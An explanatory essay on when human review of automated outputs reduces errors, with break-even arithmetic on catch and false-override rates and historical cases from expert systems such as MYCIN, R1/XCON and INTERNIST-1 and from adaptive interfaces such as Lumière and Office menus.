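# When human oversight of automated outputs is effective: lessons from expert systems and adaptive software

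## What human review is for and how to tell whether it helps

In human review, or human oversight, a person checks an automated system's output and can correct, reject or stop it. Organisations use it when a system saves enough work to be worth using but makes too many mistakes to run alone. For example, a pharmacist checks the doses that a program has calculated, or a benefits officer reads an automatic refusal before the letter goes out. The system need not involve artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Union's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), covers programs that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data.

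Assigning a person to review outputs does not guarantee a working check. Under the EDPS guide, oversight is "effective" only if it improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) likewise requires that oversight reliably reduce the risks of using the system. Both definitions require looking at results, which can be calculated with simple arithmetic when the aim is to catch errors.

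### The systems and the reviewer's place

An expert system is a program that applies rules or knowledge from human specialists to give advice or decisions in a narrow field. Tax-return software, for example, takes details of the user's income and children and applies rules that tax specialists worked out beforehand. A decision aid, such as the blind-spot light in a car's wing mirror, alerts or advises a person who makes the final decision. Adaptive software changes its behaviour during use, in response to data or its user's actions, or through retraining. A spam filter is adaptive if it learns from the messages its owner marks as junk.

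One product can fit several of these descriptions. Tax software that suggests a deduction and leaves the taxpayer to accept it is both an expert system and a decision aid. But the term "decision aid" describes only the formal division of labour. EDPS argues that if a person accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, regardless of who signs it.

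Human review takes three main forms. Under approval, a person approves or changes each output before it takes effect, as when a loan officer must confirm every credit decision. The reviewer has a chance to catch every error, but must spend time on every case, including the great majority that were already right.

Under supervision, a person watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong, as a driver does in a car that steers itself on the motorway. The output takes effect unless the person acts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, separates monitoring from intervention, and either can fail on its own. The driver may miss a cue because the display hides it or shows it too briefly, or may see the problem but lack the time or means to override the steering.

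In an audit, a person examines a sample of finished cases, such as 200 of last month's 10,000 refund decisions. This is usually too late to prevent harm in those cases, and a random 2% sample will contain only about 2% of the errors. EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because the reviewer can act before the output takes effect. That seems right for individual cases. But an audit shows how often the system goes wrong and in what sort of case, and it can also show whether the people doing approval or supervision are catching errors.

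### Errors that get through, and errors that reviewers add

A system's mistake can get past a reviewer in two ways. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety trade press, gives the example of a clinician who does not respond to an excessive dose because no warning appears. Similarly, Alberdi et al. (2009) describe how an experienced radar operator may overlook a target that the computer failed to highlight, though he would have spotted it without the computer. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, such as prescribing a wrong dose that the program proposed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, traces both kinds of error to automation bias, which means relying on an automated output instead of looking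 for and weighing the evidence oneself.

The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. Omission and commission errors both lower it. A missing warning counts as a wrong output because it amounts to the output "this is safe", and leaving it out can make a review look much more effective than it is. Suppose a prescription checker gets 50 prescriptions wrong, 30 by giving no warning of a dangerous dose and 20 by warning about a harmless one. A pharmacist who looks only at the warnings can catch at most 20 of the 50, a catch rate of 40%.

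Detecting an error does not guarantee that it will be corrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food-assistance payments, assigns the two steps separate probabilities. At the simulation's standard settings, an AI tool flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among those flags. Reviewers therefore correct 64% of the detectable errors, and a smaller share of all errors because the tool cannot detect some kinds.

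Reviewers can also introduce errors. The false-override rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes that organisations distinguish four outcomes: an error corrected, an error accepted, a correct output needlessly changed, and an unclear case passed to someone else. Once someone has settled the unclear cases, an organisation can calculate both rates from these records and a count of the correct outputs that the reviewer left alone.

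### The break-even condition

Take a task with two possible answers, such as paying or refusing a claim. Whenever the reviewer changes an output, the change either repairs a wrong answer or spoils a right one, since there is no third answer to choose. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × error rate > false-override rate × (1 − error rate)

where the error rate is the system's own, before anyone reviews it. The left side is the share of all cases that the reviewer repairs and the right side is the share that the reviewer spoils. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, do the same bookkeeping for systems that combine human and AI answers: final accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the errors that human answers repair, minus the correct answers that they replace with wrong ones.

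If a system gets 5% of 1,000 cases wrong, it produces 50 wrong outputs and 950 correct ones. A reviewer with a 40% catch rate fixes 20 of the 50 errors. If the same reviewer has a false-override rate of only 2%, they also change 19 of the 950 correct outputs to wrong ones. Reviewing all 1,000 cases therefore reduces the number of errors from 50 to 49.

Now suppose a new version of the system gets only 1% of outputs wrong, and the reviewer works exactly as before. The reviewer repairs 4 of the 10 errors and spoils 2% of the 990 correct outputs, which is about 20.

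| System's error rate | Wrong before review | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 26 |

*Per 1,000 cases, with a 40% catch rate and a 2% false-override rate.*

So a review that helped a mediocre system more than doubles the errors of a good one. Catching more errors would not fix this, because a reviewer who caught all 10 would still spoil about 20 correct outputs. For review to help, the ratio of the catch rate to the false-override rate has to exceed (1 − error rate) ÷ error rate, which is 19 when the system errs in 5% of cases and 99 when it errs in 1%. With a 40% catch rate, review of the better system helps only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about 4 in every 1,000 correct outputs. Both rates may shift when the system changes, so an organisation would have to measure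 them again after an upgrade.

The catch rate and the false-override rate also tend to rise and fall together. Langer and colleagues treat spotting bad outputs as a signal-detection problem, in which a person must use imperfect evidence to separate faulty cases from sound ones. Someone who becomes more suspicious without getting better at telling them apart will catch more errors but also overturn more correct outputs. If urging the reviewer to be sceptical lifts the catch rate from 40% to 60% and the false-override rate from 2% to 4%, then at a 5% error rate the reviewer repairs 30 of every 1,000 cases and spoils 38.

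Planning models sometimes leave out false overrides, in which a reviewer changes a correct output. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always right, a deliberate simplification to isolate the effects of the review budget and of the threshold for sending cases to a person. The assumption is reasonable for that purpose, but anyone who uses it to decide whether to introduce review sets the false-override rate to zero and so rules out the possibility that review does harm.

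### When mistakes differ in cost

The condition so far treats every mistake as equally bad. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that false alarms and misses often differ in seriousness, so a review that looks nearly useless when they are weighted equally can be valuable or damaging.

If wrongly refusing a benefit claim does five times as much harm as wrongly paying one, the effect of the 20 repairs and 19 spoiled cases depends on which way the reviewer changes decisions. If every change turns a refusal into a payment, the repairs remove 100 units of harm and the spoiled cases add 19. If every change turns a payment into a refusal, the repairs remove 20 units and the spoiled cases add 95. The number of errors is the same either way. The condition accounts for unequal harms if its left side is multiplied by the average harm that a repair prevents and its right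 side by the average harm that a spoiled case causes. For the system that errs in 1% of cases, a repair would have to prevent about five times the harm that a spoiled case causes before review reduced total harm.

Checking whether an output is right also takes time and effort, which the reviewer spends on correct outputs as well as wrong ones. At three minutes a case, the 1,000-case review takes 50 hours and leaves one fewer error. In the food-assistance simulation, a reviewer uses up time on a flagged error even when they fail to correct it.

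### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

After the review in the 5% example, 951 of 1,000 answers are correct. A second reviewer who approves nearly everything, repairing one answer and spoiling none, would reach the same figure, and so would a third who repairs 45 and spoils 44. A manager who sees only "95.1%" cannot tell these reviewers apart, although the second is barely reviewing at all and the third finds almost every error but badly needs help with leaving correct answers alone. The figure also doesn't show that the 19 people whose correct decisions the first reviewer spoiled are different from the 20 whose wrong decisions that reviewer repaired.

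Whether human review helps depends on how well reviewers can recognise when the system is wrong and they are right, which neither's accuracy when working alone measures. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines a hospital whose diagnostic program is right in 90% of cases and whose doctors are right in 80%. Accuracy would fall to 80% if the doctors substituted their own diagnosis every time they disagreed, but would rise above 90% if they overrode the program only when it was wrong and they were right, provided such cases existed. This problem is common because, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) observes, organisations often adopt such systems in the hope of outperforming human experts.

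Help from an AI can raise a person's overall accuracy while lowering it on the items the AI gets wrong, which are the only items where a reviewer can improve the result. Shi and colleagues therefore report human accuracy separately for the items the AI got right and the items it got wrong.

### Purposes other than catching errors

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a policymaker might want a person involved, and correction is only one. Correction includes more than fixing factual mistakes. For example, a doctor may set aside a treatment recommendation that is sound for most patients because this patient refuses blood transfusions. A person may also serve as a backup when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, slow a process that runs dangerously fast, or connect the system to the people who use it. Less admirable reasons include protecting a job and showing that somebody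 has taken action. A policymaker may therefore want a person involved even if this makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

Accountability means that someone answers for the decision. Crootof and colleagues consider it legitimate to hold the reviewer responsible if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. If any of these is missing, the reviewer may be blamed for an outcome they could not have changed, while the people who designed or bought the system escape blame. Determining whether the reviewer had real authority requires examining what they could see and do and how much time they had, because a catch rate does not measure these things.

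The right to be heard protects the person affected by a decision. An essay in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, argues that institutions with the power to imprison people or cut off their benefits owe them a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what that would mean for them. The essay also cites the American ruling in *Morgan v. United States*, which requires the person who hears a case to decide it. An official who listens sympathetically but leaves the decision to the program does not meet that standard. European law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* finds no guidance on how to judge the quality of a review afterward.

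In-Mind recommends settling the purpose of a review before designing it, partly because a visible human can raise public trust in a system without improving anything. The purpose also affects when the reviewer should be involved. An agency whose system errs in 1% of cases might want an official to approve every decision so that claimants have someone to talk to. With the reviewer in the example, this would add about 16 wrong decisions per 1,000. If the official instead heard only the claimants who object, with full power to reverse the outcome, claimants would still have the right to be heard and most of the correct decisions would be left alone.

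## What happened when expert systems were put to work

Starting in the 1970s, researchers and companies built expert systems to do specialists' work, such as choosing an antibiotic or working out how the parts of a large computer fit together. They usually intended a person to check the program's answer before anyone acted on it. Published accounts rarely give figures for how often that person caught errors or overrode correct answers, but they do show who checked the answers, what the checkers compared them with, and how much work it took.

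### How a rule-based program reached a conclusion

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University began in 1972, advised doctors on serious infections. The doctor typed in facts about the patient, and the program applied if–then rules that its builders had obtained from specialists. *Knowledge Based Systems*, an online introduction to the technology, reproduces one of these rules. If the patient has a primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood with no known source elsewhere), the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the gut is the suspected point of entry, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

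The 0.7 is a certainty factor. It expresses how strongly a specialist thinks the conditions support the conclusion, on a scale where 1 means certainty. It is not a frequency, since nobody had counted such patients and found Bacteroides in 70% of them. MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of its weakest condition. If the doctor was sure of the first two conditions but only 0.6 sure about the gut, the rule contributed 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If a second rule then supported the same organism with a strength of 0.3, that rule removed 30% of the remaining doubt:

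0.42 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.594

Several weak clues could therefore add up to a fairly strong conclusion, even when they were really the same clue in different forms.

A doctor could ask for an explanation at two points. Typing "why" in reply to a question displayed the rule that required the answer, and typing "how" after a conclusion displayed the rules that had led to it. For example, a doctor who typed "why" when the program asked about the gut would see the Bacteroides rule and the conditions that the patient already met. Later products kept the idea. Nexpert, a commercial tool for building expert systems, had a "why?" button that displayed the current rule, and a second click gave a broader explanation.

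These explanations let a doctor check that the program had the right facts and had applied its rules as written. They were less helpful when a rule was missing. In a sample consultation in *Knowledge Based Systems*, MYCIN lists two likely organisms, E. coli and Pseudomonas. The doctor rejects Pseudomonas and notices that two other organisms should be on the list. TEIRESIAS, a companion program for tracing MYCIN's errors, displays the rule behind Pseudomonas, and the doctor judges the rule correct. The rule had applied only because MYCIN had not identified the organism's family, and MYCIN had no rule that could identify it from this patient's findings. TEIRESIAS helps the doctor find this gap by listing the rules that might have identified the family but failed to apply.

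This fault-finding is impressive, but it starts only because the doctor already knows the answer is wrong. A doctor who didn't know that would have asked "how" and seen a sound rule, properly applied.

### MYCIN: advice that only other experts could judge

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten patients with meningitis, an infection around the brain that often has to be treated before the laboratory has identified the organism. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose difficult and varied cases from a county hospital's records. For each patient, MYCIN supplied one prescription and people supplied nine: five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor, a medical student, and the doctors who had treated the patient.

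Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written which, or that one prescriber was a program. They classed each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or better (of 80) | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
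|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best specialist. Ten cases are too few to rank it confidently against the faculty, but they suggest that it performed at a similar level. Because the evaluation was blinded, the judges' feelings about computers are unlikely to explain this result.

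The judges marked even the top-rated prescriber's choices unacceptable 35% of the time, and they disagreed with each other. For one patient, MYCIN chose penicillin alone, and so did four of the judges. The other four added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. If one judge from each group reviewed MYCIN's prescriptions in a hospital, one would approve this prescription and the other would overrule it. Until someone settles which judge is right, the second judge's change could count as either a caught error or a false override.

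The laboratory eventually identified the organism, which allowed a more independent test. MYCIN's treatment would have worked against it in all ten cases, but so did the treatment the patients received, partly because their doctors often prescribed more drugs than necessary. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Doctors can stop the surplus drugs when the laboratory reports, so the hospital already had a way to cope with uncertainty without a computer.

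No doctor in the study received MYCIN's advice and decided what to do with it. The results are therefore evidence about the advice, but they don't show whether a doctor reviewing it would have prescribed better than the doctor or MYCIN alone.

MYCIN never entered routine care. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had described it as a research system that needed more evidence of reliability and effectiveness before clinical use. After the 1979 test, Yu and colleagues thought its reliability had been shown, but left open whether practising doctors would accept the program, whether patients would benefit, what it would cost, and what its legal implications would be. A higher test score would not have answered these questions. Using MYCIN also took effort. The sample consultation goes through 15 questions before the first list of organisms appears, and a doctor who doubted the list would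 then have had to trace the rules or work out the case unaided.

### R1: diagrams that someone had to build from

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers assemble a VAX computer from a catalogue of about 400 components, so most of the systems it sold were unique. Employees called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and drew diagrams for the technicians who built the machine. R1, which Digital renamed XCON, took over the drafting in January 1980. *The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project, describes how he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it.

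R1's rules look like MYCIN's but rely on more certain facts. One rule for placing a circuit board requires, among other things, that the cabinet have enough free slots of the right type. This rule needs no certainty factor because anyone with the specifications can count the slots.

Before using the program, Digital gave it 50 recent orders and had six experts examine the results. The experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the other 48. That is roughly 58 hours, or nearly 350 person-hours if all six attended throughout. They found 12 mistakes, ten of which involved details finer than the human editors normally worked out. McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the faults after each batch of ten orders and reran the failures with the next batch, so the program was improving while the experts counted its mistakes.

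The former technical editor for these machines then became R1's "supervisor". He examined each diagram and passed the correct ones to the technicians, who would then try to build what the diagrams showed. This was approval in the strict sense, by someone who had done the job himself.

From May to December 1980, as more plants began to use R1, their supervisors reported problems with about 40% of orders. An engineer investigated each report, and the causes were split fairly evenly among five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, faulty input, and cases where R1 was right and the person reporting was confused. If each report concerned one problem, every 100 orders produced about 24 reports of genuine faults in R1, 8 of faulty input and 8 false alarms.

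Many people at Digital were disturbed because they had expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right soon after the test. But 12 mistakes in 50 orders is also 24 per 100. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but it seems at least as likely that the expectation was wrong as that the program had got worse. McDermott's explanation is that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

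On these rough figures, the supervisors were worth having. Even if they had changed the output in every reported case, they would have had three chances to fix an R1 error for each correct output they put at risk. The number of errors they missed is unknown, so the share they caught can't be calculated. The engineer's investigation added a second check, which made it less likely that a supervisor's misunderstanding would become a new rule.

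*Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, gives R1's accuracy as 95–98% by 1986, after 80,000 orders. The figure is second-hand and may not count the same mistakes as the 1980 reports. When R1 was wrong on 24% of orders, checking every diagram reduced the number of errors if the supervisor's catch rate was a little over three times the false-override rate. If the 1986 figure is about right, the catch rate would by then have had to be 19 to 49 times the false-override rate.

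One of the most useful complaints was about output that R1's designers considered correct. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and R1 added the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a plant manager explained that these additions made the diagrams useless for assembly, because the plant built what it could from the parts ordered and asked the customer about the rest. McDermott's team changed R1 to configure such orders a second time without the parts that could not yet work. The six experts had checked whether the configurations were correct, which did not show whether a plant could use the diagrams.

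### The work of keeping the rules right

A supervisor who corrects a diagram fixes only that order. Someone has to change the program to prevent the same mistake in later orders, and at Digital this became a permanent job.

| Date | Rules in R1 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Demonstration version for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Special cases added with the help of experts |
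| June 1980 | about 500 | Program rewritten |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New functions and repairs |
| Mid-1980s | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the United States, and some other machines |

After the demonstration, McDermott guessed that R1 had about half the knowledge it needed. It turned out to need twice as many rules for special situations as for the basic task. The experts could not simply list these rules in advance, and mostly recognised what was missing when they saw R1 get an order wrong. Checking the output therefore also taught the builders the job.

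Adding a rule was easy, but the accumulated rules became repetitive and hard to follow. Four people spent about four person-months on the rewrite that cut the program to 500 rules. It then grew by roughly 350 rules in six months, and only about 100 of those filled gaps revealed by the problem reports. The other 250 were for the second pass for incomplete orders, special requirements from large customers, and floor plans for the computer room. These were new demands, so even a program that did the original task perfectly would have needed maintenance.

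Digital planned a group of 12 for R1's first year in service, including three people to collect component data and five to maintain and develop the program. New programmers took about three months to learn the language McDermott had used to write the rules. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. He thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people to support such programs.

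Smaller systems could be much easier to maintain. For *Expert systems in UK business*, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins updated a 1984 survey by visiting companies they expected to have interesting experience. Most of the working systems were simple, and the typical one had taken between three person-months and two person-years to build. The updated survey describes maintaining them as a serious responsibility, but far less work than maintaining large programs in COBOL, the standard business programming language of the time. This need not contradict Polit, since a small system built from one colleague's rules of thumb contains far less that can go out of date than a program covering a manufacturer's whole catalogue.

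But the only thing to check a small system against may be the person whose rules it contains. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that part of a program might reflect only what one expert claimed to do, as long as other specialists found it plausible. Plausibility can be a weak test. *Knowledge Based Systems* mentions a comparison of two programs for diagnosing plant diseases, one built from an expert's stated rules and the other from rules an algorithm derived from examples. The second diagnosed better, and the expert agreed that its rules were better than his own.

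### INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek Oracle"

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, attempted diagnosis across all of internal medicine. Its builders spent 15 person-years profiling more than 500 diseases. The program gave each candidate disease points for the patient's findings that the disease could explain, and subtracted points for findings it could not explain and for expected findings that were absent. When several diseases could explain the same findings, the program could settle on the highest-scoring one immediately if it led by at least 90 points. Otherwise, the program requested more information.

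Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on 19 published cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital. They compared its diagnoses with those of the hospital's clinicians and of the expert who had discussed each case in print. They judged accuracy mostly by the pathologists' findings, which confirmed 43 major diagnoses in all.

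| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated firmly | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, as the leading possibility | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program did somewhat worse than the clinicians and clearly worse than the discussants. How much the doctors could have corrected it depends on whether they went wrong on the same patients. Of the 18 diagnoses that INTERNIST-1 missed, only 7 were ones that both the clinicians and the discussant got right. The program also gave five firm diagnoses that were wrong, and in four of those cases the discussant was wrong too. INTERNIST-1 was right in seven instances where the clinicians or the discussant had failed, and a doctor who trusted their own view over the program's would have rejected some of those correct diagnoses. The numbers are small, but they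 suggest that a skilled reviewer would have found many of the program's errors hard to spot, because the cases were hard for people too.

The 19 cases also make the program look more capable than it was. Miller and colleagues began with 42 and reasonably dropped every case in which a major diagnosis was missing from the program's knowledge, because it could not have got those right. They estimated that the program covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a patient has three, the chance that it covers all of them is about 0.75³, or 42%. INTERNIST-1 would therefore have been unable to give a complete answer for more than half of unselected patients with three major diagnoses.

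The program's most common error was attributing a symptom to the wrong cause. Once it had settled on a disease, it treated every finding in that disease's profile as explained and stopped considering that finding. In one case it attributed a patient's low blood potassium to a brain disorder that follows liver failure. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for another cause, but it did not. It also could not withdraw a diagnosis when contrary evidence appeared. Miller and colleagues judged it too unreliable for clinical use.

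Eight years later, two members of the Pittsburgh group, Miller and Masarie (1990), argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* that such programs also gave doctors the wrong role. They held that an overambitious model of diagnostic support had contributed to the systems' limited use. Under this model, the doctor hands the whole problem to the computer and waits for an answer, as the ancient Greeks consulted an oracle.

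In a sample INTERNIST-1 consultation, the user first typed in 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent, using the program's own vocabulary of some 3,550 terms. The program could not represent time, so it could not record the order in which the symptoms appeared, which the doctor knew and may have thought important. A doctor in this position has done a lot of work but is still badly placed to judge the result.

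The Pittsburgh group responded by redesigning INTERNIST-1 as QMR, which, according to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, replaced the oracle with a more interactive approach under the user's control. The doctor could then supply what the program lacked. The risk is that doctors who choose what to look up will look up whatever fits their first idea, and lose the benefit of a program that checks for rare diseases without prompting. The argument against the oracle carries weight because it comes from people who had built one, but it rests on their experience, not on a trial comparing the two designs.

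### Whether a quick outside check made the difference

Unlike MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, R1 went into regular use. Its output also got the quickest independent test, because technicians had to build a computer from its diagrams and could see whether the boards fit. The laboratory could identify a MYCIN patient's organism only after treatment had begun, and checking INTERNIST-1's answers meant waiting for a pathologist. This suggests that human review generally works best where an independent physical or procedural check follows soon.

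These cases give the rule only limited support, though it is plausible. No hospital had doctors routinely reviewing the output of MYCIN or INTERNIST-1, so the apparently successful review at Digital cannot be compared with one that failed. R1 also had other advantages, including definite rules, experienced supervisors and a staff to repair it. McDermott's figures do not separate the errors that supervisors found on paper from any found during assembly.

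The incomplete orders show that the check also has to test the right thing. A computer with R1's extra parts would have gone together well. The plant's procedure for dealing with customers exposed the problem after the program had been in use for six months.

The abdominal-pain program of the British surgeon F. T. de Dombal was in some ways a better test, because doctors used it on real patients and an operation often showed within days whether the diagnosis was right. Miller and colleagues cite it as an example of statistical methods proving useful in a narrow field. But the hospitals in its multi-centre trial introduced the program together with a structured form for recording symptoms and feedback to doctors on their performance. Even without a computer, a form can prompt a hurried doctor to ask a question they would have skipped, and feedback can correct a bad habit. Comparing accuracy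 before and after these changes therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from the program. Measuring the program's own effect would require a comparison group of doctors who used the form and received the feedback but never saw the computer's diagnosis.

### How long the systems lasted

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up commercial systems from the early and mid-1980s. He took a subset of systems from a 1987 catalogue, traced them by telephone and collected details of each. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

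Many expert systems were short-lived, and the most important causes appeared to be managerial rather than a failure to meet technical or economic goals. Users did not accept the system, its developers left, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins had formed a similar impression in Britain, where large first projects seemed more likely to fail, mainly because of how people reacted to them.

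This does not prove that the programs were sound. A program can meet its technical target and still make mistakes, as R1 did when it passed its test despite 12 mistakes in 50 orders. Managerial problems can also become technical ones over time. If Digital had lost the people who maintained R1, the program's diagrams would have become less accurate with each new component, and the plants would have had good technical reasons to stop using it.

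*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a much more favourable picture. It found records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or less, and it calls expert systems indispensable to effective management. However, the survey drew on published articles, and people are more likely to write about a system that works. Articles also describe a system only as it was at the time of writing, so one described in 1988 and switched off in 1990 still counts towards the 440, whereas Gill's study counts it as a failure. If the 440 had lasted no better than Gill's systems, fewer than 150 would have been thriving five years later. Both counts can be right, but only Gill's study indicates how long an organisation could expect to keep such a system.

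Other favourable evidence came from people with an interest in the systems being judged successful. *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management* reports how 74 knowledge engineers, the specialists who build these programs, rated the benefits. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated that several hundred medium-sized or large systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use in the United States. The newsletter drew on software vendors as well as users, described its method as "less than scientific", and acknowledged that its past figures had usually been a little high.

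None of these surveys measured how well people checked the programs' output, but the losses that Gill describes would have weakened the checking too. A supervisor who reports a bad rule needs somebody who can change it. After that person has left, the supervisor can only keep correcting the same mistake by hand.

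## Overseeing software that changes while it is used

Every repair to R1 also changed what its supervisors needed to look for. A supervisor who knew that the program tended to misplace a particular circuit board would check that board first. After an engineer fixed the rule, this habit wasted time, and if the fix made the program misplace another board, the supervisor had no particular reason to check that one. Adaptive software creates the same problem more often, sometimes without anyone telling the reviewer about the change.

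Experienced reviewers rarely check everything equally. They learn where a system goes wrong and concentrate on those cases, which is sensible as long as the pattern holds. If a change moves errors to cases they check less closely, they can catch a smaller share of the errors even though the software has become more accurate. How much this matters depends largely on how fast the software changes and whether reviewers can tell that it has changed.

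### Interfaces that adapt to their users

Microsoft's Lumière project, which began in 1993, tried to infer what a person using a spreadsheet wanted to do and whether they would welcome help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes how the researchers started by having people do this job. Experts in a separate room watched the screens of Excel users with different levels of skill and typed advice to them. The users knew that the help was experimental, but they took it seriously even when it was wrong, and often began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts then concluded that they had guessed the user's goal correctly and gave more of the same advice. Software that learns from its users' reactions can make the same mistake, because a user who follows a bad suggestion looks much like one who wanted it.

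The prototype gave a probability to each of about 40 problems, using clues such as a search through several menus, an undone command or a sudden pause. It also calculated the probability that the user wanted help at all, and offered help in a small window if that probability was above a threshold. The user could change the threshold with a slider in the window, which closed by itself if ignored. Suppose, for illustration, that users want help 10% of the time, and that a long search followed by a pause is six times as likely when they want help as when they don't. The search and pause then raise the odds that the user wants help from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. The window would appear with a threshold of 30% but not with one of 50%. The prototype also kept a lasting record of the tasks each user had mastered.

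Much of this was missing from the Office Assistant, the animated paper clip that Microsoft shipped in Office 97. It covered thousands of possible goals, but it kept no profile of the user, considered only a few recent actions, and showed the results of its probability model only when the user asked for help. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project*, a web page about the research, that a fairly simple set of rules made the character appear with unrequested tips. The researchers had worried that such tips would distract people.

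In Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy*, Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, argues that the decisive mistake was an offer to help write a letter, which appeared whenever someone typed "Dear" and a name. He also doubts that the probability model was good enough to be truly helpful, because Office had too many commands. Microsoft never shipped the full prototype, so nobody knows whether users would have liked it better. But the letter prompt seems to have come from a fixed rule, so Clippy's reputation is weak evidence against software that adapts.

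The menus in Office 2000 did adapt, opening with a short list of commands and dropping any that the user had not chosen for a while. In Hardcore Software's *052. Alleviating Bloatware, First Attempt*, Sinofsky recalls that some corporate customers worried about telephone support, because the person giving instructions could not know which items the caller saw. A team of reviewers would have the same problem if each person's copy of a program had adapted differently, because one reviewer's tip about where the program goes wrong might not apply to a colleague's copy.

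In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere measured how menus that change affect users' speed. Twenty-seven people made the same 200 selections twice with each of three menus, which all had a section at the top for four items. The static menu kept the same four items there, the adaptive menu updated them based on the user's recent and frequent selections, and the adaptable menu let users choose them. In the second round, people took an average of 307 seconds with the static menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. Fifteen of the 27 preferred the adaptable menu.

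The researchers knew in advance which items people would select and put the four most frequent at the top of the static menu, an advantage few designers could give it. In the first round, people took 411 seconds with the adaptable menu, whose top section was still empty, and 354 seconds with the adaptive one. So the adaptive menu was slower than an ideal arrangement but faster than one that nobody had tailored to the task.

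Adaptation may disrupt users less if the familiar parts of the screen stay where they are. In *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues tested one design that copied useful commands to an extra toolbar and another that moved them, displacing neighbouring commands. In a timed test, eight people were significantly faster with the copying design than with no adaptation, while the gain from the moving design was not statistically significant. The researchers also suspect that the frequency of change matters, because menus that changed once per session had done well in an earlier study, whereas Findlater and McGrenere's menus could change after every selection.

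Eight people is a small sample, and finding a button is a different task from finding an error. Still, the design is easy to copy on a reviewer's screen. A program that learns to give new warnings can put them in their own panel and leave everything else in place.

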